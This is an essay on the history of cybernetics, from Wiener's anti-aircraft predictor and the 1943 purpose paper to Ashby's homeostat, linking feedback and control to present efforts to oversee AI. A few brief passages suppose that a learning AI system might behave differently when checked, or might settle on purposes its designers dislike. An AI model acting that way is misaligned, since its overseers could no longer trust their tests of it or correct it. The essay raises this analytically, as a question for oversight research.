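# Early Cybernetics on Controlling Machines, and What It Anticipated About Controlling AI

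## What the early cyberneticists meant by control

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. It took shape in the United States, Mexico and Britain in the 1940s. Its founders used "control" to mean keeping a system close to a goal by measuring what it actually does and adjusting what it does next. Between about 1940 and 1964 they applied that idea to guns, ships, nerves, chess programs and imaginary demons. Some of them also asked what would happen to people who handed decisions to machines that plan and learn. Present work on controlling artificial intelligence (AI) addresses some of the same questions, though it uses the word "control" in a different sense.

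Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who did most to found the field, coined the name "cybernetics" in 1947 from the Greek for "steersman", which also gave English "governor" by way of Latin (Wiener, 1948, *Cybernetics*). He wanted the name to recall the steering engines of ships and an 1868 article by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell on governors, the devices that hold a steam engine to a steady speed. The engineering was old, but according to the historian of science Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the new step was to generalise it as far as it would go. This began with a 1943 paper that treated purpose, in animals and people as well as machines, as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

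### People, meetings and books

Wiener (1894–1964) taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on predicting aircraft flight paths for anti-aircraft guns, and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, then at Harvard Medical School, joined them in comparing such machinery with the nervous system. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, studied similar questions independently and built a machine that searched for a stable state. Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded information theory and wrote a detailed plan for a chess-playing computer. John von Neumann designed computers at Princeton and, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, wrote the 1944 book that set out the mathematical theory of games.

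Von Neumann and Wiener called a first joint meeting of engineers, physiologists and mathematicians at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44. A longer series of ten meetings, the Macy conferences, followed in New York. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) records that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation sponsored them from 1946 to 1953 and that the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch chaired them. At the first, in March 1946, von Neumann described the state of digital computing, Wiener spoke on self-regulating machines and Rosenblueth spoke on purposive behaviour, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*. The regular members included an ecologist, a philosopher, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson.

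The organisers changed the title of the series repeatedly. The word "cybernetics" entered it only in 1949, when the engineer Heinz von Foerster found the existing title dauntingly long and proposed Wiener's term instead. The geneticist Max Delbrück, who came to the fifth meeting, later called it "vacuous in the extreme". Written proceedings exist only for the last five conferences, so it is hard to tell who took which idea from whom in the early years.

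Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948. His version for the general reader, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, came out in 1950, and he revised it in 1954. Ashby published *Design for a Brain* in 1952 and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. Wiener's second edition of *Cybernetics*, in 1961, added a chapter on machines that learn and reproduce themselves. His last book on the subject, *God and Golem, Inc.*, came out in 1964. By then AI was a research field of its own. Husbands, Holland and Wheeler (2008), in *The Mechanical Mind in History*, call the cybernetic movements the prehistory of AI, and add that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon knew that prehistory well.

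### The feedback loop

Feedback means using the measured result of past action to adjust the next action. A feedback loop needs a goal, a measurement, an error (the difference between the two) and a correction based on the error. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, gives the example of a lift. The outer door should open only if the lift is actually there, not just because it ought to have arrived, since otherwise a passenger may step into an empty shaft.

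How large the correction should be is a separate matter, and a little arithmetic shows why it is delicate. Suppose that a room stands at 16 degrees and the target is 20. At each step a controller reads the thermometer, works out the error and changes the temperature by some multiple *k* of that error:

new temperature = old temperature + *k* × (20 − old temperature)

| Multiple *k* | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | What happens |
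|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19.5 | Approaches 20 from below |
| 1.5 | 16 | 22 | 19 | 20.5 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2.5 | 16 | 26 | 11 | 33.5 | Swings ever wider |

Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *k*. With *k* at 0.5 the error halves every time. With *k* at 1.5 it also halves, but changes sign, so the room is too warm, then too cold, then too warm again by less. With *k* at 2.5 the error grows by half at every step. The dividing line is *k* = 2, where the room swings between 16 and 24 for ever. In the last row of the table the thermometer is accurate, the target is right and every correction points in the right direction. The controller fails only because it pushes too hard. (A report that arrives late can do the same damage.)

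Correcting too weakly is also a fault. If someone opens a window and the room loses one degree at every step, the temperature settles where the correction just replaces the loss, at 20 − 1/*k*. That is 18 degrees when *k* is 0.5 and 19 when *k* is 1. A stronger correction holds the room closer to its target against disturbances, until it is strong enough to make the temperature unstable.

Wiener met this trade-off in guns. In warm weather a gun turret swings easily; with frozen or sandy grease it lags behind its orders. A feedback element that reads the lag and adds an extra push makes the gun perform much the same in either condition, but too hard a push sends it past its mark and into widening oscillations. *Cybernetics* puts the point in a formula. If a motor multiplies its input by *A*, and the system subtracts λ times the motor's output from the original input, the whole system multiplies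 its input by

*A* / (1 + λ*A*)

If λ is 1 and *A* is 100, the result is about 0.99. If stiff grease halves *A* to 50, the result is still about 0.98, so the feedback has nearly cancelled the effect of the grease. But a real motor responds with a lag, so *A* varies with the frequency of the signal, and the expression becomes infinite if *A* reaches −1/λ. This is the mathematical form of the trouble in the last row of the table. Wiener compared a badly designed thermostat to a patient with an injured cerebellum, whose hand swings past a cigarette and back again when reaching for it.

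On one view, feedback explains less about control than the enthusiasts hoped. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a notebook entry called *Cybernetics* (1996), objects that control in animals, machines and societies works by rather different mechanisms, and that the likenesses stop at generalities such as "feedback". He adds that animals have some control without feedback, which is plainly right and also true of machines. A heating system that uses the weather forecast to fire the boiler before the cold arrives controls the room's temperature without waiting for an error. In 2021, though, Shalizi took back part of the criticism. He had assumed that people already understood the need for a working feedback channel wherever it mattered, and he now thought that too optimistic.

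### Orders without reports

Wiener illustrates that need with the control room at the locks of the Panama Canal. Orders go from the room to the locomotives that tow the ships, to the sluices and to the gates. Indicators in the room, which Wiener calls telltales, show whether the equipment has carried out its orders as well as received them. Without the telltales, a lock master might assume that a locomotive had stopped when it had not, and "rush the huge mass of a battleship into the gates".

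Sending an order to a machine, the machine receiving it, and the machine carrying it out are separate events, and only the last keeps the battleship from hitting the gates. *Cybernetics* gives a similar example of a railway signalman who pulls a lever in winter. The points may have frozen, or snow may have bent the signal arm, so every switch and signal has a telltale in the tower that indicates its position. Wiener likens this to the naval rule that a subordinate repeats each order aloud. But a sailor who repeats an order shows only that he heard and understood it. The telltale is better evidence because it depends on the actual position of the points.

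Wiener applied the principle to armies and institutions. In 1777 General Burgoyne marched down from Canada to meet a second British army, but through carelessness that army's orders never left England. Wiener blamed the defeat at Saratoga on this failure. A university or company whose officials only send messages downwards runs the same risk of basing its policy on a false picture of what its staff know. In the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener also made this a political complaint, objecting to organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. He ascribed that ideal to fascists and to strong men in business and government.

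### Looking ahead in games

A thermostat acts on an error after it has occurred, but a chess player has to anticipate errors, because one can mean losing the queen. Games therefore gave the cyberneticists a model of a different skill, making good choices in advance against an opponent who is trying to make them fail. Three ideas from that work recur in the cases that follow.

A game tree contains every way a game could continue, with a branch for each legal move, further branches for each reply, and so on until the game ends. A player can know the whole tree for noughts and crosses, but the tree for chess is far too large. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand ways for White to move and Black to reply, and that there are about 10¹²⁰ ways to play a game of 40 moves each. A machine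 that examined one of these every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. In principle, every chess position is already a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, so Shannon imagined two perfect players sitting down and looking at the pieces for a moment, after which they agree to a draw or one of them resigns.

Minimax chooses the move on such a tree that leaves the player best off if the opponent makes the best replies. Shannon's example gives White three possible moves and Black three replies to each, and scores the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for White. Black will choose the lowest score available, which is +1 after White's first option, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White therefore plays the first, even if another move could lead to a higher score after a mistake by Black. To look further ahead, the machine starts from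 the last positions it has calculated and works backwards, taking the lowest score at each of Black's turns and the highest at each of White's. The rule is cautious by design, and in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* Wiener thought it too cautious for war, where Napoleon had beaten the Austrians in Italy by counting on their habits instead of preparing for a perfect enemy.

An evaluation function supplies the scores. No machine can follow the tree of chess to the end, so it has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the position is. Shannon's formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. It then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. If White has an extra rook and five more legal moves, while Black has an extra knight and an extra pawn,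 White leads by 5 + 0.5 − 3 − 1 = 1.5. The king counts 200, more than everything else together, so the machine will sacrifice anything else to avoid checkmate. Shannon called his smaller weights rough estimates and warned that the formula misleads in the middle of an exchange, when White has just taken a queen and is about to lose one. The machine maximises this score, which is only a stand-in for winning. Wiener had sketched much the same scheme in a note to *Cybernetics* two years before.

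### Two senses of control

The thermostat, the gun and the lock master all exercise steering control, which means they use feedback to keep a system near a goal. People who worry about controlling AI usually mean instead the ability of humans to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Regulators use the word in this second way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four specified risks, including loss of control. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives the fuller phrase, "loss of control over the model concerned".

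The heated room shows how much the two senses of control can differ. A system that holds the room at exactly 20 degrees has excellent steering control. Suppose the occupant wants 17 but the dial has jammed. If they open a window, the controller treats the cold air as another disturbance and burns more fuel, so its excellent steering keeps them from getting the temperature they want. Conversely, someone who can switch a heater on and off has full control of it in the second sense, even if the temperature swings from 11 degrees to 33.

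Yet the first sense bears on the second. People who watch an AI system, compare its behavior with what they intended and correct it are part of a larger feedback loop, like the signalman in his tower. They too need reports of what the machine has done, not only of what they told it to do, and their corrections must be the right size and arrive in time. The analogy is weakest when it comes to measurement. A frozen railway switch does not move because it has a telltale on it, whereas a machine that learns, or that plans several moves ahead, might well behave differently when someone is checking. How useful steering control is for understanding the control of AI depends a good deal on how much that difference matters. The problem hardly arose in the first machine that Wiener and Bigelow tried to build, though its target was an aircraft with a pilot in it.

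## The anti-aircraft predictor and the definition of purpose by behaviour

In 1940 a shell from a heavy anti-aircraft gun could take twenty seconds to reach a high-flying bomber. A bomber doing 200 miles an hour covers more than a mile in that time, so the gunners had to aim at a place it had not yet reached. Their instruments calculated that place on the assumption that the bomber would fly straight. From the end of that year Wiener and Bigelow, an electrical engineer who had worked for Sperry Gyroscope and IBM, tried to build a better machine that would use an aircraft's recent movements to estimate where it would be when the shell arrived. The National Defense Research Committee, a wartime research agency, funded the work, and the mathematician Warren Weaver ran its fire-control section.

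### Extrapolating a flight path

The simplest method multiplies the aircraft's velocity by the time the shell will need and adds the result to the present position. Some predictors found the velocity by comparing the present position with an earlier one, which engineers called a memory point. With a memory point ten seconds old and a shell that needs twenty seconds, the rule is

predicted position = 3 × position now − 2 × position ten seconds ago

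If an aircraft was at the 1,000-yard mark ten seconds ago, is at 2,000 yards now, and keeps the same speed and course, it should be at 4,000 yards when the shell arrives 20 seconds from now. This straight-line rule triples any error in the present reading. A tracking error of 15 yards would do little harm if the gun were firing at the aircraft's present position, but it shifts the predicted position by 45 yards, which can turn a hit into a miss. The rule also assumes perfectly straight flight, which no pilot achieves even when trying to.

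Wiener first tried circuits that came close to perfect anticipation, and simulated them on a mechanical computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They predicted well while the target kept a straight course but overshot enormously when it turned onto another, as Wiener (1942) reported in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*. The closer he brought the circuits to perfect anticipation, the more erratic they became at corners, a fault similar to that of a thermostat that corrects too strongly. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, records that Wiener thought the difficulty fundamental and compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

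He then turned to statistics. The new method assumed no particular shape for the path and measured how much an aircraft's past movements reveal about its later ones. Its basic quantity was the autocorrelation. To find it, multiply each value in a record by the value a fixed number of seconds later, and average the products over the whole record. If an aircraft that is drifting left is usually still drifting left five seconds later, the five-second figure will be large. From such figures Wiener calculated a set of weights, and the prediction was a weighted sum of the last ten seconds of readings:

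position in 20 seconds = y₀ × position now + y₁ × position 1 second ago + … + y₁₀ × position 10 seconds ago

The memory-point rule is a special case of this formula, with y₀ = 3, y₁₀ = −2 and all other weights zero. Wiener instead took his weights from recorded flights, which helps only if the statistics of one flight resemble those of the next.

Wiener also had to decide what "best" meant. The gunners wanted hits, but hits are awkward to handle mathematically, so he minimised the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. He knew that this substitute was faulty, because a shell that bursts 100 yards away is as useless as one that bursts a mile away, yet its squared error is far smaller. Suppose that one predictor misses by 30, 30, 30 and 300 yards, and another misses by 60 yards every time. Their mean squared errors are 23,175 and 3,600, so this measure strongly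 favours the second. But if a burst destroys anything within 40 yards, as Wiener assumed, the first predictor scores three hits and the second scores none. Like Shannon's score for a chess position, the objective was a stand-in for what its designer wanted.

### Pilot and aircraft as one device

To test the method without an aircraft, Bigelow built an apparatus that produced curves rather like flight paths. Clockwork moved a spot of light across the wall of a room, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. Bigelow deliberately made this hard by using a control that had a misleading feel and set the second spot's speed rather than its position. Wiener described the task as "strictly beyond [the operator's] capacity for accurate performance". One pen recorder drew the gap between the spots. Another drew the same signal after it had passed through a predicting circuit, which Wiener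 and Bigelow had adjusted to the statistics of earlier runs.

In July 1942 Weaver and three colleagues came to see the predictor. George Stibitz of Bell Labs, who worked the control himself, recalled, "It gave me the feeling of having my mind read." Weaver was impressed too, but Mindell quotes him wondering whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

The apparatus dealt only with the combined result of a person, a sluggish control and a moving target, and contained no model of the operator's thoughts. Wiener proposed to treat a bomber in the same way. The historian of science Peter Galison gives an example in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). If an aircraft rocks from side to side every two seconds, the cause may be its design, a clumsy pilot or the wind, but the cause makes no difference to hitting it. The pilot sees an error and corrects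 it, the aircraft responds late, and the predictor uses only the resulting path. Engineers call something they study only through its inputs and outputs a black box.

Galison adds that Wiener was not very successful at using one pilot's data to predict where another pilot would be. According to Galison, the machine started each time with an empty record and filled it with the movements of the pilot overhead. The version Wiener tested at the end of 1942 worked differently, using weights calculated in advance. But it had a closely related problem, because weights that suited one flight did worse on another.

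### Forty-three hits against forty-one

The Army's anti-aircraft board gave Wiener the records of flights 303 and 304 over Camp Davis, North Carolina. In December 1942 he calculated weights from flight 303 and compared his method with a ten-second memory point on both flights. On flight 303, his prediction was closer 90 times out of 134 and had a smaller mean squared error. But it scored only 43 hits to the memory point's 41, a difference Wiener called "scarcely enough to justify the construction of new apparatus". The memory point did better on flight 304, which he had not used to set the weights.

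In January 1943 Wiener ran another comparison, which included a method that Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs had proposed. Bode's method keeps the memory point fixed at one moment early in the flight. This time the statistical method used data from both flights to correct the sideways errors of Bode's method.

| Test | Flight | Fixed memory point | Ten-second memory point | Statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
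| December 1942 | 303 | not tried | 41 hits | 43 hits |
| December 1942 | 304 | not tried | 53 hits | 48 hits |
| January 1943 | 303 | 6 hits | 22 hits | 23 hits |
| January 1943 | 304 | 35 hits | 55 hits | 49 hits |

The methods differed between the two months, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. In every row the crude ten-second rule does about as well as the elaborate one, or better. Wiener could easily improve the score on either flight separately but not on both at once, a problem statisticians now call overfitting. He thought a proper design would need records of tens and probably hundreds of flights.

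Wiener thought the method failed mainly because an aircraft has too many chances to change its path in twenty seconds. The method might have done better at shorter ranges, but there it competed with light, rapid-firing guns whose crews could watch their tracer shells and correct their aim. He concluded that existing instruments were much closer to the best possible than he had expected, and that the effort should go into making them faster to produce and simpler to use. Bigelow had lost faith in the method some weeks earlier and had doubted that Wiener would ever admit it had failed.

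The committee ended the project that January. Mindell finds the decision a little odd, since Wiener's contracts had cost less than a third of one per cent of the fire-control budget and Weaver admired the theory, which became a basis of postwar work on filtering signals from noise. He wonders whether the committee disliked having a left-leaning Jewish professor who disdained secrecy, but has no documents to confirm it. Most of the reason for the decision seems to be in the table.

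The predictor never had to deal with a pilot who was trying to defeat it. Wiener advised Weaver that deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more curved the path too much for any prediction to be worthwhile. The committee's preface to his report also pointed out that a deadly enough defence against straight flight would force enemy aircraft to stop flying straight. Something like this happened with Bell Labs' M-9 director, which guided Allied guns later in the war without using Wiener's results. It worked best against aircraft flying straight and level, and Mindell writes that enemy bombers quickly learned not to do so. Its great success came in 1944 against the V-1, a pilotless German flying bomb. Between 17 July and 31 August the automated guns shot down 1,286 V-1s, 34 per cent of the attack. The V-1 held its course, which suited the M-9 perfectly, but new radar and fuses also helped, as did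 moving the guns to the coast, where they could fire freely.

### Purpose as something an observer can see

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short philosophical paper, appeared in the month the contract ended. Margaret Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", in an interview quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. The paper proposed studying any object by what it does to its surroundings and what they do to it, leaving aside its internal structure. It defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then narrowed this wide class in four steps.

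"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. Not all machines qualify. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement isn't directed towards a final state. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful because its movement is directed towards such a state.

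Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback, which here means that signals from the goal correct the action while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any such correction, whereas a target-seeking torpedo steers all the way. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserved the old philosophical word "teleological", which means directed towards an end, for behaviour with feedback. An anti-aircraft shell of 1942 had none, since nothing could correct it after it left the gun. The proximity fuse, a miniature radar that set off the shell near an aircraft, added limited feedback, because a signal from the target now determined when the shell exploded but could not change its course.

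Behaviour with feedback can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order, because it extrapolates one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target and firing an anti-aircraft gun require second-order prediction, because the thrower or gunner must foresee the path of the projectile as well as the target's. An animal's senses also limit what it can predict. A bloodhound cannot predict from a scent, because the scent gives it information about place but not time.

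Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that the same classification covers machines and living things, and that no difference in kind between them had appeared so far. They allowed that the two differ greatly in structure, and remarked that the ultimate model of a cat "is of course another cat". They also concluded that science could use the concept of purpose again. Philosophers had distrusted teleology because it seemed to let a future event cause an earlier one. A torpedo that corrects its present error involves no such backward causation, because it responds only to signals that have already reached it.

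"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is less strictly behaviourist than its opening suggests. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they defended the idea of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. They called it a physiological fact that a person who lifts a glass of water selects the purpose and not the individual muscle contractions. Feedback is also partly a fact about internal structure. An observer who cannot open the torpedo to look for feedback has to move the target and see whether the torpedo turns.

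### The brick and the roulette wheel

Seven years later, Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the whole scheme in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that a perfectly still object shows "behavior" on this definition as long as other things move around it. His examples against the definition of purpose, which Najafi and Galison recount, are stronger. A clock runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. A brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by. Each reaches a final condition that stands in a definite relation to some other event, so each should count as having a purpose. A roulette wheel would also seem to acquire one if somebody fixed a lead weight to its rim. Every process ends somewhere, and an observer can call the ending a goal. Taylor suspected that nobody could pick out the goal of an inanimate process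 without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with some irritation that there seemed to be little in their paper "to which he does not emphatically object". They accepted that the loaded wheel was purposeful, but distinguished it from torpedoes and predictors because it is passive. This was a concession, since in 1943 they had made purposeful behaviour a subdivision of active behaviour. They also explained that they used the same words for people and machines because the only fruitful methods for studying human behaviour also apply to mechanical objects. In a passage that Galison (2001) quotes in *Pragmatism at War*, they concluded that "as objects of scientific enquiry, humans do not differ from machines". This claim about method leaves open whether people have something that machines lack.

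Feedback answers the brick example better than passivity does. If the passer-by steps aside, the brick falls where it would have fallen anyway, but if the ship turns, the torpedo turns too. The clock fails the same test, since moving the New Year would not change when it broke. Feedback still doesn't settle which goal an object has, and this part of Taylor's objection remains. A torpedo that steers by a ship's magnetic field might have either the ship or the field as its goal, and the two coincide unless another magnetic source, such as a large magnet, is put in the water. Taylor also pointed out that people do not need to watch their own behaviour to know what they are trying to do, which a definition based on outside observation does not explain.

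### Did the picture of the human being come from an enemy?

Galison argues that cybernetics modelled the human being on the bomber pilot. Wiener could not question the pilot or even see him, so he treated pilot and aircraft as a self-correcting machine. He then analysed the Allied gunner in the same terms, with one delay between decision and command and another between command and movement. In Galison's account, he went on to extend the analysis to people in general, and came to treat a thermostat, a guided torpedo and a hand reaching for a glass as the same kind of feedback system. By late 1944 Wiener was inviting the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring to list supposedly mental functions so that he could reduce them to circuits, and Boring gave him fourteen. Galison contrasts the image of the enemy pilot as cold and calculating with two other wartime images, the racist one of the Japanese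 as subhuman and that of anonymous city-dwellers far below a bomber.

Other engineers had described people as feedback devices before Wiener did, and they were describing people on their own side. Mindell found a May 1941 letter to Weaver in which the engineer Harold Hazen, after visiting the Army's anti-aircraft researchers, urged a study of "the human being as a servo", or self-correcting mechanism. Wiener first mentioned the idea in the spring of 1942. That May, E. B. Ferrell of Bell Labs analysed the gunner's eye, brain and muscles, together with the handwheel and gears, as one feedback loop that might become unstable. The committee was soon paying psychologists to test how exercise, loud noises, electric shocks and drugs affected men at the controls. These researchers could talk freely to their subjects, so the enemy's inaccessibility did not lead them to treat a person as a mechanism.

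The 1943 paper can also be traced to physiology. Rosenblueth had worked with Walter Cannon, whose 1932 book *The Wisdom of the Body* described how the body keeps its internal conditions steady, and *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* traces the paper to that work. Pickering also credits Rosenblueth's thinking as the reason the paper does not separate machines from animals. The paper's examples are mostly cats, frogs, snakes and a patient with a damaged cerebellum, and it never mentions a bomber pilot, perhaps partly because of wartime secrecy. Its central idea was not entirely new, since the philosopher R. B. Perry had published a very similar account of purpose in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples.

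Historians have also looked beyond the war for the origins of cybernetics. *The Cybernetic Apparatus* (Geoghegan, 2012) places it after decades of programmes, many of them under the Rockefeller Foundation, that used new media instruments to reform the natural and human sciences. Geoghegan has since argued that anthropology "figures decisively" in its rise. His work is more relevant to how the movement spread than to where the definition of purpose came from.

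The predictor fits Galison's thesis less well than its reputation suggests. Its data came from flights over North Carolina and from somebody chasing a spot of light in a laboratory, and Wiener excluded the pilot who fights back. Galison is most convincing on method. Gunners did have to predict a person they could know only from outside, and Wiener continued to imagine knowledge as a contest with an opponent, including the two devils of his later books. Galison does not claim that cybernetics could only have arisen this way. The evidence supports a weaker version of his thesis, in which the enemy pilot gave Wiener a reason to work from outputs alone, while Allied gunners and physiology supplied much of the picture of the human being.

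### Measuring goals in AI systems

Researchers now ask whether AI systems pursue goals, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow asked of torpedoes. The reason is partly the same, since knowing an agent's goal helps to predict what it will do. A common method takes a candidate goal and compares the agent's actions with the best possible ones for reaching it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies a weakness in this method, which is that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. Bigelow's operator, for example, constantly failed to follow the light because Bigelow had made the task too hard, though he was trying to. Comparing his movements with ideal tracking would have underrated his commitment to the task.

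One remedy is to separate effort from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring how fully a language model uses its relevant capabilities to pursue a goal that the experimenters give it. Psychologists do something similar when they time how long people persist at anagrams, sometimes including ones with no solution. On this approach, the operator would lose marks only for tracking the light less well than he could. But the method does not help with Taylor's problem of finding out which goal a system has, because the experimenters choose the goal themselves.

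The 2026 work comes closer to that problem. It begins with ordinary tests of ability, then changes the grid in which the agent moves, keeping the task equally difficult, to see whether the behaviour stays the same. It also sets tasks with several goals, including some that are only a means to others. These tests are a more careful version of moving the target to see whether the torpedo turns. The 2026 work also examines the model's internal representations, a kind of evidence that the 1943 paper set aside. Wiener could not see inside the cockpit. Even with access to a model's internals, researchers still have to decide which patterns count as a goal, and that requires some prior idea of what the system is trying to do.

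## Ashby's homeostat and the law of requisite variety

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purpose for machines that somebody had already wired to pursue a target. Ashby asked how an animal gets the right wiring when nobody designed it for its environment. His answer was the homeostat, a machine he described in 1948 that changed its own connections at random until they kept it stable. He later worked out the law of requisite variety, a limit on what any regulator can do. The law bears on whether people can oversee a machine with more possible actions than they can check.

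### Four magnets and a table of random numbers

An animal survives only while certain quantities, such as its temperature and blood volume, stay within limits. Ashby called these its essential variables. The homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top whose position represented one of these variables. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) explains that a wire on each magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at either end, so that the unit's output current grew as the magnet swung away from the centre. This current passed through a coil in each of the other three units and pulled on their magnets, so the effects of any magnet's movement returned to it by several routes.

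Every connection had a direction and a strength. With suitable settings the magnets came to rest in the centre and returned there when pushed, but with unsuitable ones they drove one another outwards, faster and faster. When a magnet had swung about 45 degrees, a relay closed and moved a stepping switch in that unit to the next of its 25 positions, which gave the unit's connections new values. Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers, so the new setting was no more likely to work than the old one. The switch kept stepping until the magnet came back within its limits. The four units' switches together allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

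If someone connects the heated room's controller backwards, the multiple *k* becomes negative. With *k* at −0.5 and a target of 20 degrees, a room that starts at 16 goes to 14, then 11, then 6.5. An ordinary thermostat would keep cooling the room indefinitely. Now suppose that a temperature below 10 makes the controller take the next *k* from a random list, and that this happens to be 0.5. The room goes to 13.25, then about 16.6, and approaches 20. The temperature stays above 10, so *k* doesn't change again. Ashby called this kind of system ultrastable because it replaces its own unstable arrangements until it finds a stable one.

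In the simplest demonstration, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from its central position, the switch moved to a new setting, and that setting happened to make the unit stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth succeeded. With two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second, and the machine regained stability by reversing the effect of the second on the first.

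In another test, Ashby tried a complication he had thought of only after building the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The units became unstable and stepped through new settings until they became stable. But these settings depended on the fibre, and when he gently lifted it away the machine became unstable again. An AI system's good behaviour in training may likewise depend on some feature of the training that nobody meant to be permanent.

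Ashby also trained the homeostat by punishment. He wanted the second magnet to move the opposite way when he pushed the first. If it moved the same way, he forced the third to an extreme position, which set the switches stepping. After two punishments the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it did so again in the next two tests. Ashby pointed out that the trainer in such an experiment is part of the feedback loop, because what the trainer does next depends on what the machine has just done.

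These results are mixed for anyone who wants to direct such a machine. When Ashby rewired a connection, the homeostat cancelled the change as it would any other disturbance. He got the response he wanted only by arranging for the alternative to push a magnet past its limit. Even then, he did not choose which of the 390,625 settings would produce it.

### A machine that looks for purposes

Wiener learned of Ashby's work only in the early 1950s, according to Steve Heims's introduction to *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In the book's 1954 edition, Wiener called the idea of a random mechanism that seeks its own purpose "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". He added that a machine designed to avoid breakdown "will look for purposes which it can fulfill".

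Wiener's remark is true of the homeostat in a limited sense. Ashby never specified how its magnets should affect one another, and the machine arrived at an arrangement that actively resisted disturbance. But he had fixed the overall purpose, stability, when he chose the 45-degree limits. The remark is more worrying for a machine with more ways to avoid breakdown than the homeostat's four magnets allow, since its designers may not like the purpose it finds.

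Ashby presented the homeostat and spoke about a mechanical chess player at the ninth Macy conference in March 1952 (Asaro 1999, *Bibliography*). Some of the audience were unconvinced. Bigelow doubted that a random search should be called learning, and questioned whether the machine had much to do with a nervous system. The complaint about learning is fair, because by Ashby's own definition of trial and error, each new trial is "not specially related to the preceding, nor better than it, but only different". The homeostat kept no record of the settings that had failed, or of those that had worked and might work again.

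Random search also slows quickly as the number of connections grows. If a machine had twenty connections, each with two possible directions, and only one combination were stable, it would need about a million trials on average. Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated the device inside a robot and found that it took longer when units were added. Ashby stressed that ultrastability saves the designer work. A conventional automatic pilot must be joined to the ailerons with care, or it will make every roll worse, whereas an ultrastable one could start with random connections. A conventional system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments, but he reckoned that an ultrastable one needs only about six items of specification. However, the machine has to go through failed trials instead, and an aircraft may not be able to tolerate many of them.

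Ashby sometimes claimed too much for the idea. He wrote that all isolated systems whose present state determines the next one move towards equilibrium. In another notebook entry, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Shalizi objects that some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states without settling. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, goes further and argues that Ashby helped cause the collapse of cybernetics by extending the idea of a machine to learning and adaptation.

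### Regulation as a game

The homeostat reacts only after a limit has been crossed, and it has no information about what went wrong. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) asked what a regulator could achieve if it detected each disturbance in advance and always made the best response.

In Ashby's account, a good regulator keeps information about a disturbance from reaching what it protects. Someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell whether it is hot outside. A tortoise's shell blocks disturbances passively, while a fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry, so that his blood volume stays much the same as if there had been no duel.

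Ashby turned the fencer's problem into a game. A player called D, for disturbance, picks a number. The regulator, R, sees the number and picks a Greek letter, and a fixed table gives the outcome. One of his tables, turned on its side, looks like this:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | k | m | b | c | h | j | a | l |
| β | f | e | k | b | q | h | d | p | n |
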